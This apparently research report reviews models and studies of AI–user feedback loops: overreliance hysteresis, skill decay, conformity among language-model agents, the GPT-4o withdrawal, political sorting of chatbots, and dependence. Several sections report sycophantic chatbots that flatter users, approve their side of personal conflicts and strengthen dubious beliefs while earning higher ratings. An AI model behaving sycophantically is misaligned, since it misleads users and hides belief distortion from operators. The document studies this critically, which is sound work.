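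Biswas's explanation is that the users differed and their conditions kept changing. In the equation, everyone faces the same *c* and gives up checking at the same point. In the simulation, some users were better at checking than others, tasks varied in difficulty, and *c* shifted as people learned, so users gave up checking at different points. Differences between users reduce the effective value of θs. With θs = 6, a reduction of a third is enough to remove the second stable regime.

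This may not be the whole reason, because at θ = 30 and s = 0.6 the product is 18, and differences would have to reduce it by more than three quarters. Another possible reason, based on a rough estimate from the reported figures, is that the simulated population never had a careful regime. Biswas measures overreliance by how often users accept answers unchecked and how wrong those answers are. The score was already 0.30 with no social pull, and it reached 0.52 when almost nobody checked. More than half of the answers therefore went unchecked even without social pull. This corresponds to a *c* slightly below zero, but two regimes can exist only when *c* is within an interval above zero. It is still unknown whether a population with good reasons to check would show hysteresis.

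The simulation also compared changes to the interface. In the baseline, a weak AI system helped with hard tasks and users could see one another's unchecked use, with s = 0.3. Regret is the value users lose compared with making the best choice each time.

| Interface | Decisions in which users checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: unchecked use visible | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cost of checking cut by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |
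| Pull of unchecked use cut by 40 per cent | 17% | 0.20 |
| Checking visible as well | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checking visible reversed overreliance completely when the pull toward checking was strong (1.0, against 0.3 toward skipping it), but weaker settings gave only partial recovery. Making checking easier did little, because users still saw everyone else skipping it. At s = 0.3, the product θs is only 3, so even the simple equation predicts no hysteresis in the baseline. The comparison suggests which interfaces to test in real workplaces, but it doesn't show which of them would reverse overreliance in a group that was stuck in it.

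### Skills that may not grow back

Hysteresis can also arise within a person or team if skills are hard to rebuild. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems as a stock *z* between 0 and 1. People maintain it through exploratory work, such as diagnosing faults and testing alternatives, and lose it when they stop. With the paper's illustrative settings, and *e* for the amount of exploratory work that people still do themselves, the equation is:

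dz/dt = 4ez²(1 − z) − (1 − e)z

The first term is what practice adds and the second is what disuse takes away. Because the first contains z², an hour of practice does much more for a skilled team than for one that has forgotten nearly everything. Battu justifies this by pointing out that rebuilding a skill often takes mentors, working routines and some existing competence.

Without AI, *e* is 0.85 and skill has two stable levels, 0 and about 0.95, with the dividing line at about 0.046. An assistant that only supplies answers lowers *e*, to 0.25 at full use. Once the intensity of AI use passes 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, the high level no longer exists and skill decays toward zero.

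How long the team uses AI then matters a great deal. The next table gives this report's calculations for a team at the high level that switches to full AI use and later stops completely. One unit of time is how long a team doing no exploratory work would take to lose 63 per cent of its skill.

| Time at full AI use | Skill when AI use ends | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.19 | Returns to 0.90 in about 3 units |
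| 5 units | 0.050 | Returns to 0.90 in about 20 units |
| 6 units | 0.024 | Keeps falling toward zero |

After about 5.1 units, removing the AI is no longer enough to restore the team's skill. Training that raised its skill back above 0.046 would let the rest return through ordinary work. With these settings, a team gets stuck only if it has lost about 95 per cent of its original skill. Battu chose the values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

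The result also depends on assuming that unskilled people gain much less from practice. If the gain were proportional to *z* instead of *z*², any remaining skill would eventually grow back under these settings. An assistant that asks for the user's own diagnosis first, or offers competing hypotheses, may instead increase exploratory work.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim with a different model. They argue that once human capability is close to zero, even complete removal of the AI cannot restore it on any practical timescale. Their equation for capability *H*, where *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, is:

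dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

If the AI is gone, nobody can delegate to it, so *D* is 0 and the second term vanishes. The first term is positive for every *H* below 1, so capability recovers fully. It takes about 4.6/α units of time to rise from zero to one half, by this report's calculation, whereas Park and colleagues put the timescale of recovery at about 100/α. Dependence can become permanent in their model through the separate equation for delegation, in which people keep delegating to an available AI because others do. This is closer to the law office than to a lost skill. A long enough ban on the tool would work in their model, but a ban of any length could fail in Battu's.

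In both cases, history matters because people's reliance determines how much they practise. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for users who rely on AI according to how well it has performed for them. Small differences in their initial skill or reliance can lead to different long-run outcomes, even when their aims don't conflict with the system's.

### Hysteresis in groups of language models

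The clearest measurement of hysteresis so far comes from a study with no human participants. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, grouped 50 copies of one language model and had them choose between two opposing opinions. At each step, one copy saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which to support. It did not see its own previous choice and had no memory of earlier steps.

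In one test, a group of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When the group started evenly split, it always settled on self-identification. The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that always supported biological sex classification. The group switched to that opinion and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

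For the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues also changed the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and then back. Over part of that range, the group held opposite opinions at the same number of stubborn agents, depending on the direction of the change.

They explain this with two numbers for each model and question: β, the strength of conformity, and *h*, the model's own leaning. If *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 to 1, the group can rest where:

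m = tanh(β(m + h))

Substituting *m* = 2u − 1, β = θs/4 and *h* = 1 − 2c/s turns this equation into the one for the law office. The condition β > 1 then becomes θs > 4, and the law office meets it with a β of 1.5.

The equation fits these groups well because they satisfy its assumptions almost exactly. All 50 agents are copies of one model with the same leaning, each sees all the others, and none learns. Biswas's simulated users differed from one another and learned from experience, and they showed no hysteresis. A group of people would be more like Biswas's users in both respects. People also remember why they held an opinion and see evidence from outside the group.

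De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. From the fitted values of β and *h*, they estimate that a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in the opinion opposed to its own leaning on more than 60 per cent of the pairs. For the Gemini and ChatGPT models tested, the estimates were about 60 and 30 per cent, respectively. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group would be enough to tip it.

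The loop experiment may not have given the group enough time to settle, which is a problem for any measurement of hysteresis. The researchers began measuring only 50 steps after each change in the number of stubborn agents. If each step updates one agent, as it does elsewhere in the study, more than a third of the group would typically not have reconsidered their opinions by then. Even a group with only one stable regime would lag behind such rapid changes, and that lag alone would make its two paths differ. The runs in which the stubborn agents left are better evidence, as are repeated runs that began with different majorities and stayed apart.

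### How to tell hysteresis from slow recovery

When people do worse after losing an AI tool, researchers first need to work out whether the people have changed or only lack the tool. An accountant who works more slowly without a spreadsheet has not necessarily become worse at arithmetic. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue that researchers should therefore compare people who have lost an AI tool with people who had a different history, at several later dates. The comparison group also changes, so if the gap between the groups closes, the AI users may have recovered or the others may have got worse.

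Several studies find that the effects of using AI can persist after people lose access to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved arithmetic and reading problems, some with AI help. After sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes, those who lost the help did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment that bears more directly on beliefs. Medical trainees who had received advice from a systematically biased AI system later made the same kind of error without it, although they were slightly more accurate on cases where its advice had been right.

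A difference soon after withdrawal could reflect slow recovery as well as hysteresis, so none of this establishes hysteresis. Park and colleagues cite a school experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it, while students with a more limited tutor did not. They see this as preliminary support for two basins of attraction, but one exam can't show whether the first group caught up later. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that the lower score is sensitive to the statistical method.

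Waiting longer helps, but it can still be unclear whether a team will recover. In Battu's model, a team that has used AI for 5 units of time will recover after withdrawal, while one that has used it for 6 will not. Yet either team's skill changes by less than 0.002 in the first unit after withdrawal. Recovery is slowest just above the threshold for recovery, and this slowing may also help warn of a tipping point.

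Battu proposes an experiment in which researchers bring everyone to the same final level of AI use by different routes and then test them on unfamiliar problems. If the results depended only on the current level of use, a model in which skill is a stock would be unnecessary. If they depended on people's history of use, and retraining closed the gap, Battu would count this as evidence for both lost capacity and hysteresis. But it would be weaker evidence for hysteresis than Battu suggests, because people who were recovering slowly would also differ by history and benefit from retraining.

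A better test would give people different amounts of retraining and track them after it ends. Under slow recovery, everyone would keep improving, and those with more retraining would be further ahead. Under hysteresis, people who had only a little retraining would slip back, while those who had more would keep improving. Individual results matter as well as the average, because an average that shows partial recovery could come from half the people recovering completely and the other half not at all.

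The same design would work for beliefs. Researchers could apply corrections of different strengths to a belief that a chatbot had strengthened, then see whether the belief returned after contact with the chatbot had ended. They might find no threshold between corrections that fade and those that hold. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a group can settle on any value and nothing pulls it back, so each correction would have a lasting effect in proportion to its size.

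### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April, and GPT-4o is the model that appears most often in the chat logs of Moore and colleagues. Willison (2025) noted at the time that accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. Many people had used GPT-4o for over a year, and users' protests led OpenAI to bring it back within days.

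The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for paying Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could choose it, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) reproduces a longer statement in which Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also wrote that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

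In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days of that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai cautions that people may exaggerate grief or anger when they write for an audience.

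GPT-4o's return did not completely restore the old conditions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users had asked for more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

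This time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that month that some users had already started to build their own versions. OpenAI also continued to offer GPT-4o to software developers. In October 2026 the Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* that the campaign was still active and that one petition to keep the model, dating from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures.

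The episode shows that users can stop an operator from removing a cause, at least for a while. OpenAI gave in to users within about a day in August 2025, and it made later models more like the one it had wanted to retire. An operator might therefore find it hard to withdraw a system that paying customers valued, even if it knew the system was distorting their beliefs.

The withdrawals of GPT-4o do not show hysteresis in beliefs. The first was too short to test whether anything would have returned to normal, and the second left users with successors that had taken on some of GPT-4o's warmth. No published study measured what users believed before, during and after their time with the model. The protests are evidence of what people wanted, but someone can want a pleasant or useful tool back without holding any false beliefs. The posts also leave out users who changed models without complaint.

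OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent counts which model people picked, so it would be the same whether or not they had kept the ideas they formed with GPT-4o. It may also overstate how easily people adapted. According to ITHome, campaigners objected that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not select GPT-4o at all. To find out whether the ideas lasted, OpenAI would have had to take GPT-4o away from some randomly chosen users before the rest, and ask both groups about the same beliefs several times over the following months.

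## How do users capture a system, and how does a system capture its users?

Users capture an AI system when their feedback mostly determines how it behaves and the people who would have countered their influence have left. A system captures its users when it mostly determines their beliefs or habits and the friends, rival sources or checks that used to correct them have lost influence. Two mathematical models from 2026 each describe only one direction. One has AI models adapting to users whose politics never change, and the other has people coming to depend on an AI system that never changes.

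A chatbot may share its users' politics because they shaped it, or because its maker built it that way and like-minded people then chose it. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research that found progressive leanings in Google's Gemini and conservative nationalist ones in xAI's Grok. To show that users captured a system, researchers would have to train copies of one model on feedback from different audiences and find that each copy's answers move toward its audience's views. They would also have to hide who is asking, because a model can adapt to the person it infers is asking without any retraining. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard tests of political bias partly measure this adaptation.

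To show that a system captures its users, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different systems, or to none, and track them for weeks or months. People's beliefs or habits would have to depend on which system they were given, and they would also have to use other sources less. A change in beliefs or habits alone would show influence but not capture.

### How users sort themselves between models

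Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, place users and AI models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The appeal of a model at position *z* to a user at position *x* is:

U = −α|x − z| + b

Here α is how much political distance matters to users, and *b* is a bonus for the model the user chose last time (it is 0 for the others). The chance that she picks a given model is e^U for that model divided by the sum of e^U over all the models. Each model then learns from those who picked it:

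zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η(f − zₜ) − λzₜ

In this rule, *f* is the average feedback from the model's current users, which reflects their own positions plus some noise. The learning rate is η, and λ is the strength of a pull toward a neutral baseline at 0.

In a simple example, two equal groups of users are at −0.4 and 0.4, and two models start close together, at −0.05 and 0.05. The study's main settings are α = 4, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, with no habit. A right-leaning user is 0.35 from the right-hand model and 0.45 from the left-hand one, so she picks the right-hand model with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁴), or 60 per cent. Left-leaning users make up the other 40 per cent of that model's audience, so its average feedback is 0.079. The model therefore moves to 0.05 + 0.05 × (0.079 − 0.05) − 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.051, and the left-hand model moves equally far the other way.

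After 100 such rounds the models stand at about ±0.20. They come to rest when learning and the neutral pull balance. For models at ±d, the average feedback is ±0.4 tanh(αd), so:

d = 0.4 × η/(η + λ) × tanh(αd)

The solution is d = 0.26, about five times the starting distance, and 89 per cent of each model's users then share its leaning. The results for two groups are this reference's own calculations. The equation has the same form as those for the law office and the groups of language models, and it also has a tipping point. With these settings, the models separate only if α is above 3. Below that, any initial difference fades and both return to neutral.

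Above the threshold there are two mirror-image stable regimes, and a slight initial difference decides which model ends up on the right. In the study's own simulations, which had four models and 5,000 users spread along the scale, the models' final positions also depended on their initial ones, with a correlation of 0.974. This reference estimates that the threshold in those simulations is also close to 3.

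A stronger neutral pull brings the models closer together and can remove the separate regimes altogether.

| Neutral pull, λ | Where the two models rest | Users who share their model's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.36 | 95% |
| 0.01 | ±0.26 | 89% |
| 0.02 | ±0.17 | 79% |
| 0.03 or more | 0 | 50% |

Somebody still has to decide what counts as neutral. In the example, the neutral point lies halfway between the two groups, but if the operator placed it further left, the pull toward it would move both models left. Törnberg and colleagues make a similar point about pooling, in which all models learn from the combined feedback of all users. Pooling prevents the models from separating, but someone must choose whose preferences to include and how to weigh them.

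### Habit and departure

In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and later chose one to use, with a reward for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the parties grew from 10.3 percentage points in the initial task to 19.9 points in the later one. Seventy-one per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

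These gaps do not determine α, because people who care a lot about a small political difference can produce the same gap as people who care a little about a large one. Under two assumptions about how different the systems seemed, the gaps give α values of 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03. Only 4.03 is above the threshold of 3, and it is also closest to the value in the main simulations.

Habit lowers the threshold for α because a user who has moved to the politically closer model is more likely to stay there than one who has moved to the other, so a slight preference has a larger effect over many rounds. With four models and a return rate of 71 per cent, this reference calculates that the effect is about 1.6 times as large as it would be without habit. The threshold is then just under 2, and three of the four values exceed it. But the calculation probably overstates the role of habit, since people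 may also return to a model because it is better or because they like the brand, as Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge.

Users who leave a model affect it as much as those who stay. At the start of the example, 40 per cent of the right-hand model's users lean left, and their feedback keeps it near the centre. Once the system settles, only 11 per cent do. Each left-leaning user who switches takes away feedback that restrained the right-hand model and adds feedback that reinforces the other model's lean. In one check, the researchers let simulated users choose as before but reassigned their feedback to the models at random, and most of the separation disappeared.

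In this study, users can leave a model only by switching to a rival. Real users can also stop using AI systems altogether, and then no system receives their feedback. Suppose a single assistant leans slightly right and has 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning users. Each month, 10 per cent of the remaining left-leaning users and 5 per cent of the remaining right-leaning users quit. After 10 months, 17 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning users remain, and the right-leaning users supply 63 per cent of the feedback. After 20 months they supply 75 per cent, even if the assistant has not changed. If it also learns from this feedback, it moves further right and gives the remaining left-leaning users more reason to quit.

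New users limit the effect. If equal numbers join from each side every month and each side's quitting rate stays constant, the audience settles at two to one. But an assistant with a reputation for leaning right may not attract equal numbers. Average satisfaction also rises when dissatisfied users leave, so the operator may mistake the loss of its critics for an improvement.

### Can political feedback change a language model?

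Törnberg and colleagues tested the learning step on three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained two copies of each, one on feedback from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and 10 per cent Republicans, and the other on the reverse. They simulated the audiences from American survey data. For each of 500 survey questions that divided the parties, the untrained model wrote eight answers. Each of fifty simulated users then preferred the answer with the most support in their own party and rejected the one with the least.

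The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also differed widely. Averaged over five training runs, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9 per cent of these questions for Qwen, 20.6 per cent for GPT-OSS and 12.1 per cent for Mistral. In every run of every model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. Qwen's copies differed almost as often on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, but the political leaning carried over less consistently in the other two models.

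The size of the effect depended heavily on the training. With fewer passes through the data and smaller adjustments, Qwen's copies differed on only 3.1 per cent of the questions and Mistral's on 3.8 per cent. Some disagreement would arise by chance, but the main experiment did not measure how much by training two copies on the same audience. A test on a smaller version of Qwen suggests that chance accounts for little. Its copies differed on 31.9 per cent of questions with separate audiences, on 16.9 per cent when half the feedback came from the general population, and on 3.8 per cent when all of it did. The researchers ran each condition only once.

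The experiment is good evidence that an audience can change a model's politics, but it provides little evidence of how much real audiences do so. The simulated Democrats all had the same preferences, as did the simulated Republicans, and the 90-to-10 split was deliberately extreme. The feedback loop also requires users to notice the differences between these copies and choose accordingly, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

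### How dependence on an AI system can sustain itself

In the opposite direction, Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, adapts the mathematics of epidemics. A share *e* of the population uses AI casually for advice and support, a share *a* depends on it, and the rest, *h*, turn mainly to other people. The variable R, from 0 to 1, measures human support, meaning how available, trusted and satisfying it is. The equations are:

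de/dt = Λ(e + a)h − (κ + δ)e

da/dt = κe − Γa

dR/dt = ρh(1 − R) − σ(a + θe)R

People start using AI because others do, at a rate Λ = β₀ + β₁(1 − R), which rises as human support R weakens. Casual users become dependent at rate κ or give up AI at rate δ. Dependent users stop at rate Γ = γ₀ + γ₁R, which falls as support weakens. Contact between people rebuilds support at rate ρ, and AI use erodes it at rate σ, though casual use erodes it only a fraction θ as fast as dependent use. Weak support therefore leads more people to start using AI and makes it harder for dependent users to stop, and both effects weaken support further.

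The invasion number is how many new users one AI user brings in, on average, when almost everyone else still relies on people. If human support stays at R, it is:

N(R) = [Λ(R)/(κ + δ)] × [1 + κ/Γ(R)]

Wang's example uses β₀ = 0.2465, β₁ = 0.6, κ = 1/3, δ = 0.15, γ₀ = 0.05, γ₁ = 0.45, ρ = σ = 1 and θ = 0.5. With full human support, a user stays casual for 2.07 units of time on average, then has a 69 per cent chance of becoming dependent for another 2 units. She therefore uses AI for 3.45 units on average and, at 0.2465 new users per unit, brings in N = 0.85 people. Because N is below 1, a small group of AI users dies out. With no human support, dependence lasts 20 units and the recruitment rate is more than three times as high, so N is 13.4.

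For the low-reliance and high-reliance states both to be stable, AI use must die out when support is strong and spread when it is weak:

N(1) < 1 < N(0)

This is necessary but not sufficient. The high-reliance state must also maintain itself at some level of support. That requires h = 1/N(R), so that each AI user brings in exactly one replacement, and ρh(1 − R) = σ(a + θe)R, so that support erodes as fast as it recovers. The state must also be stable against small disturbances. The example has three resting states.

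| State | Casual users | Dependent users | Human support, R | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reliance | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Between the two | 12% | 9% | 0.83 | No |
| High reliance | 26% | 48% | 0.29 | Yes |

In this population, a small rise in AI use fades, but a large enough rise, or a sudden loss of human support, leads to the high-reliance state. The population can then stay there after the shock has passed, as in the office that stopped checking. Lowering β₀ until N(1) is below about 0.69 eliminates the high-reliance state, although N(0) is still far above 1.

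Wang also derives a limit on β₁ below which a high-reliance state is impossible. In the example this limit is negative, so even β₁ = 0 would not meet it. But the limit is stricter than necessary. Solving the example's equations for this report shows that the high-reliance state disappears once β₁ falls from 0.6 to just under 0.5. Wang treats β₁ partly as a measure of sycophancy, so a moderately less sycophantic system might be enough to eliminate that state if the example's rates were realistic, but they are illustrative and not estimated from data.

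Contact between communities can also spread reliance on AI. When Wang linked 30 groups so that AI use in one encouraged it in others, the invasion number rose from 0.85 to 1.13. A small group of users was then enough to bring the whole network to high reliance.

### What trials of chatbot use show

Wang cites a trial by MIT and OpenAI as evidence that heavy use is associated with loneliness and dependence. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

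People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people, after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so people whose lives were becoming lonelier may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. Average loneliness and time spent with others both fell slightly over the month, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this.

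The randomized comparisons do not show a simple path from emotional closeness to dependence. At the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. Even these comparisons may be biased, because they adjust for time spent, which the assigned format itself affected (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 4.4 with text).

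The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is better evidence that AI use can weaken human support, because it varied the chatbot's behaviour at random. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. But they did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. The trial therefore supports a small loss of satisfaction but no loss of contact, whereas Wang's R combines the two. The main effects also did not differ significantly between people with strong and weak social networks. This is only indirect evidence against the assumption that weak support leads people to use AI, because the trial did not measure whether people took it up.

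Other studies find little harm or some benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), using an AI system designed to seek a relationship for a month had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The system improved people's mood only temporarily, but their attachment to it persisted. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness chatbot felt better than students without one. It also cites a study in which texting a randomly assigned person relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Wang's equations have no term for an AI system that improves users' relations with other people, for example by helping them prepare for difficult conversations.

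There is even less evidence on whether human support helps people overcome dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a design that could measure this. It assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later how much they had continued. To estimate γ₁, researchers would need to compare how quickly heavy users with strong human support and those with weak support stopped.

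### Is dependence harmful if the system is accurate?

Wang's model does not include accuracy. In the model, an AI system that flatters its users and one that gives excellent advice would produce the same high-reliance state if people adopted and abandoned them at the same rates, and the only harm in either case would be weaker human support.

Relying on a better source is often rational. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 80 per cent correctly on her own, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Only the chatbot is right on 19 per cent of all questions (0.95 × 0.2), and only the user is right on 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.8), so the chatbot is right in 83 per cent of disagreements. The user will do better by deferring to it every time. A population could also become better informed by switching from human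 advisers to a more accurate chatbot.

The argument holds only if people rely on a system because it is accurate and would notice if that changed. If the chatbot's accuracy fell to 70 per cent, it would be right in only 37 per cent of its disagreements with the user, and she should start trusting her own judgement. But she can't discover the drop if she no longer checks its answers or asks anyone else. A user is captured, rather than merely reliant, if she would keep deferring to the chatbot after it became less accurate than she is.

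People do not always choose a system for its accuracy. In another experiment reported with the three-week trial, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* also refers to research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, even though these chatbots left them less informed. The accurate answer to a personal or political question is often unclear, so users have less chance to learn whether their trust is justified.

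### What the two models leave out

Neither model includes a regulator or an operator that notices a problem and reacts. In the sorting study, the neutral pull stays equally strong however far apart the AI models move, whereas a real operator can respond to a problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update within days. A rule that limited sycophancy would lower β₁ in Wang's equations, but that change would have to be imposed from outside because the equations don't produce it.

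Wang's model treats AI as a single product, so it leaves out competition. The sorting study includes rivals, but users choose between them only by politics and habit, so a neutral model can't gain users by being cheaper or more accurate. Companies can also sort users on purpose. Stanford Graduate School of Business discusses the possibility that they will offer different models for different political views, which would separate audiences even if no model learned from its users.

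Both studies also leave out deliberate correction by users. In the sorting study, everyone's feedback reflects their own position, and nobody rewards a model for a well-argued answer they disagree with. Wang's users can't decide to see more of their friends or ask a chatbot to challenge them. Allen Brooks sought something like this correction when he took his theory to a rival chatbot.

Each model also omits the direction of influence that the other describes. In the two-group example, the AI models rest at ±0.26, closer to the centre than their users at ±0.4. If users gradually adopted the views of the model they used, they would become more moderate. By this reference's calculation, once both groups were within ±0.3, the separate regimes would disappear and the models would return to neutral. But a sycophantic chatbot may agree with each user instead of expressing an average view, and the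 three-week trial's report cites evidence that a single conversation with one can make political views more extreme. If that happened, the groups would move further apart, and so would the models that learn from them.

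## Why can usage data look healthy while beliefs shift?

The operator of an AI system is better placed than anyone to notice a shift in its users' beliefs, because it knows what they type, how they rate the replies, how often they return and what they complain about. But these data mostly measure how well the system and its users suit each other, which can be very well even when both are wrong.

Suppose that the truth about some question lies at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that users rate a model by how close its position is to their own:

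rating = 1 − |user's belief − model's position|

When the true value is 0, a user who believes it is 0.1 gives an accurate model a rating of 0.9. If the user and the model both move to 0.8, the rating rises to 1.0, although both are now badly wrong. The rating depends only on the gap between the user and the model, not on the truth, so it stays the same when both shift by the same amount in the same direction.

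Real ratings also reflect speed, clarity and, where people can check it, accuracy. A programmer whose code fails will press thumbs-down even if the reply was pleasant. The formula describes real ratings best for questions that users can't easily check, such as whether a colleague is plotting against them.

### Users judge the system by the beliefs it has given them

In the example, a user whose belief was still 0.1 would give the model at 0.8 a rating of only 0.3. The operator never receives that rating, because the user's belief has moved to 0.8 and the user now rates the model against that belief.

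In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured people's judgement and their ratings of the AI in the same experiment. They asked 800 people in the United States to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds. They instructed one version to treat the participant's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the approving version were surer that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They also rated the quality of its replies 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. An operator that saw only the ratings for quality and likely reuse would have had reason to release the approving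 version.

Asking users whether the assistant was biased would not have helped much. Cheng and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that participants called the approving version "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often with either version. In another of their experiments, 801 people read a reply and were told that either a person or an AI system had written it. They trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it changed their judgement of the conflict about as much in both cases. Low trust on a questionnaire therefore doesn't mean a system has little influence.

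The experiments had no neutral version, which Cheng and colleagues say they left out because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The critical version disapproved of everyone, including people who may have behaved well, so some of the difference in ratings could be a reasonable response to unfair criticism.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy first, and two were told to agree with the user, either mildly or strongly. In one test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version scored 81.9 per cent, the ordinary one 59.6 per cent and the strongly agreeable one 8.7 per cent. In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one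 of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the agreeable ones.

Users thus rated the most reliable version lowest, and their ratings did not distinguish a version that scored 60 per cent from one that scored 9 per cent. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. Somewhat reassuringly, the version people talked to made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, so the study does not show that ratings can miss a shift in opinion.

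### Logs record what people write

Conversation logs show a user's belief only when a message reveals it. A user who asks how to tell her sister that someone has tapped her phone makes her belief clear, but another user with the same fear may ask only how to change a password. The WildChat test had a related problem because it measured topics rather than opinions.

The largest search for distorted beliefs in an operator's own logs is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the model might distort what a user believes, the user might hand over moral judgements to it, or the user might let it make personal decisions. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones,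 and another graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the second model's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where a single level separates validating a questionable belief from confirming a delusion.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. When the model might have distorted a belief, it had usually validated something the user already thought and had rarely invented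 a falsehood.

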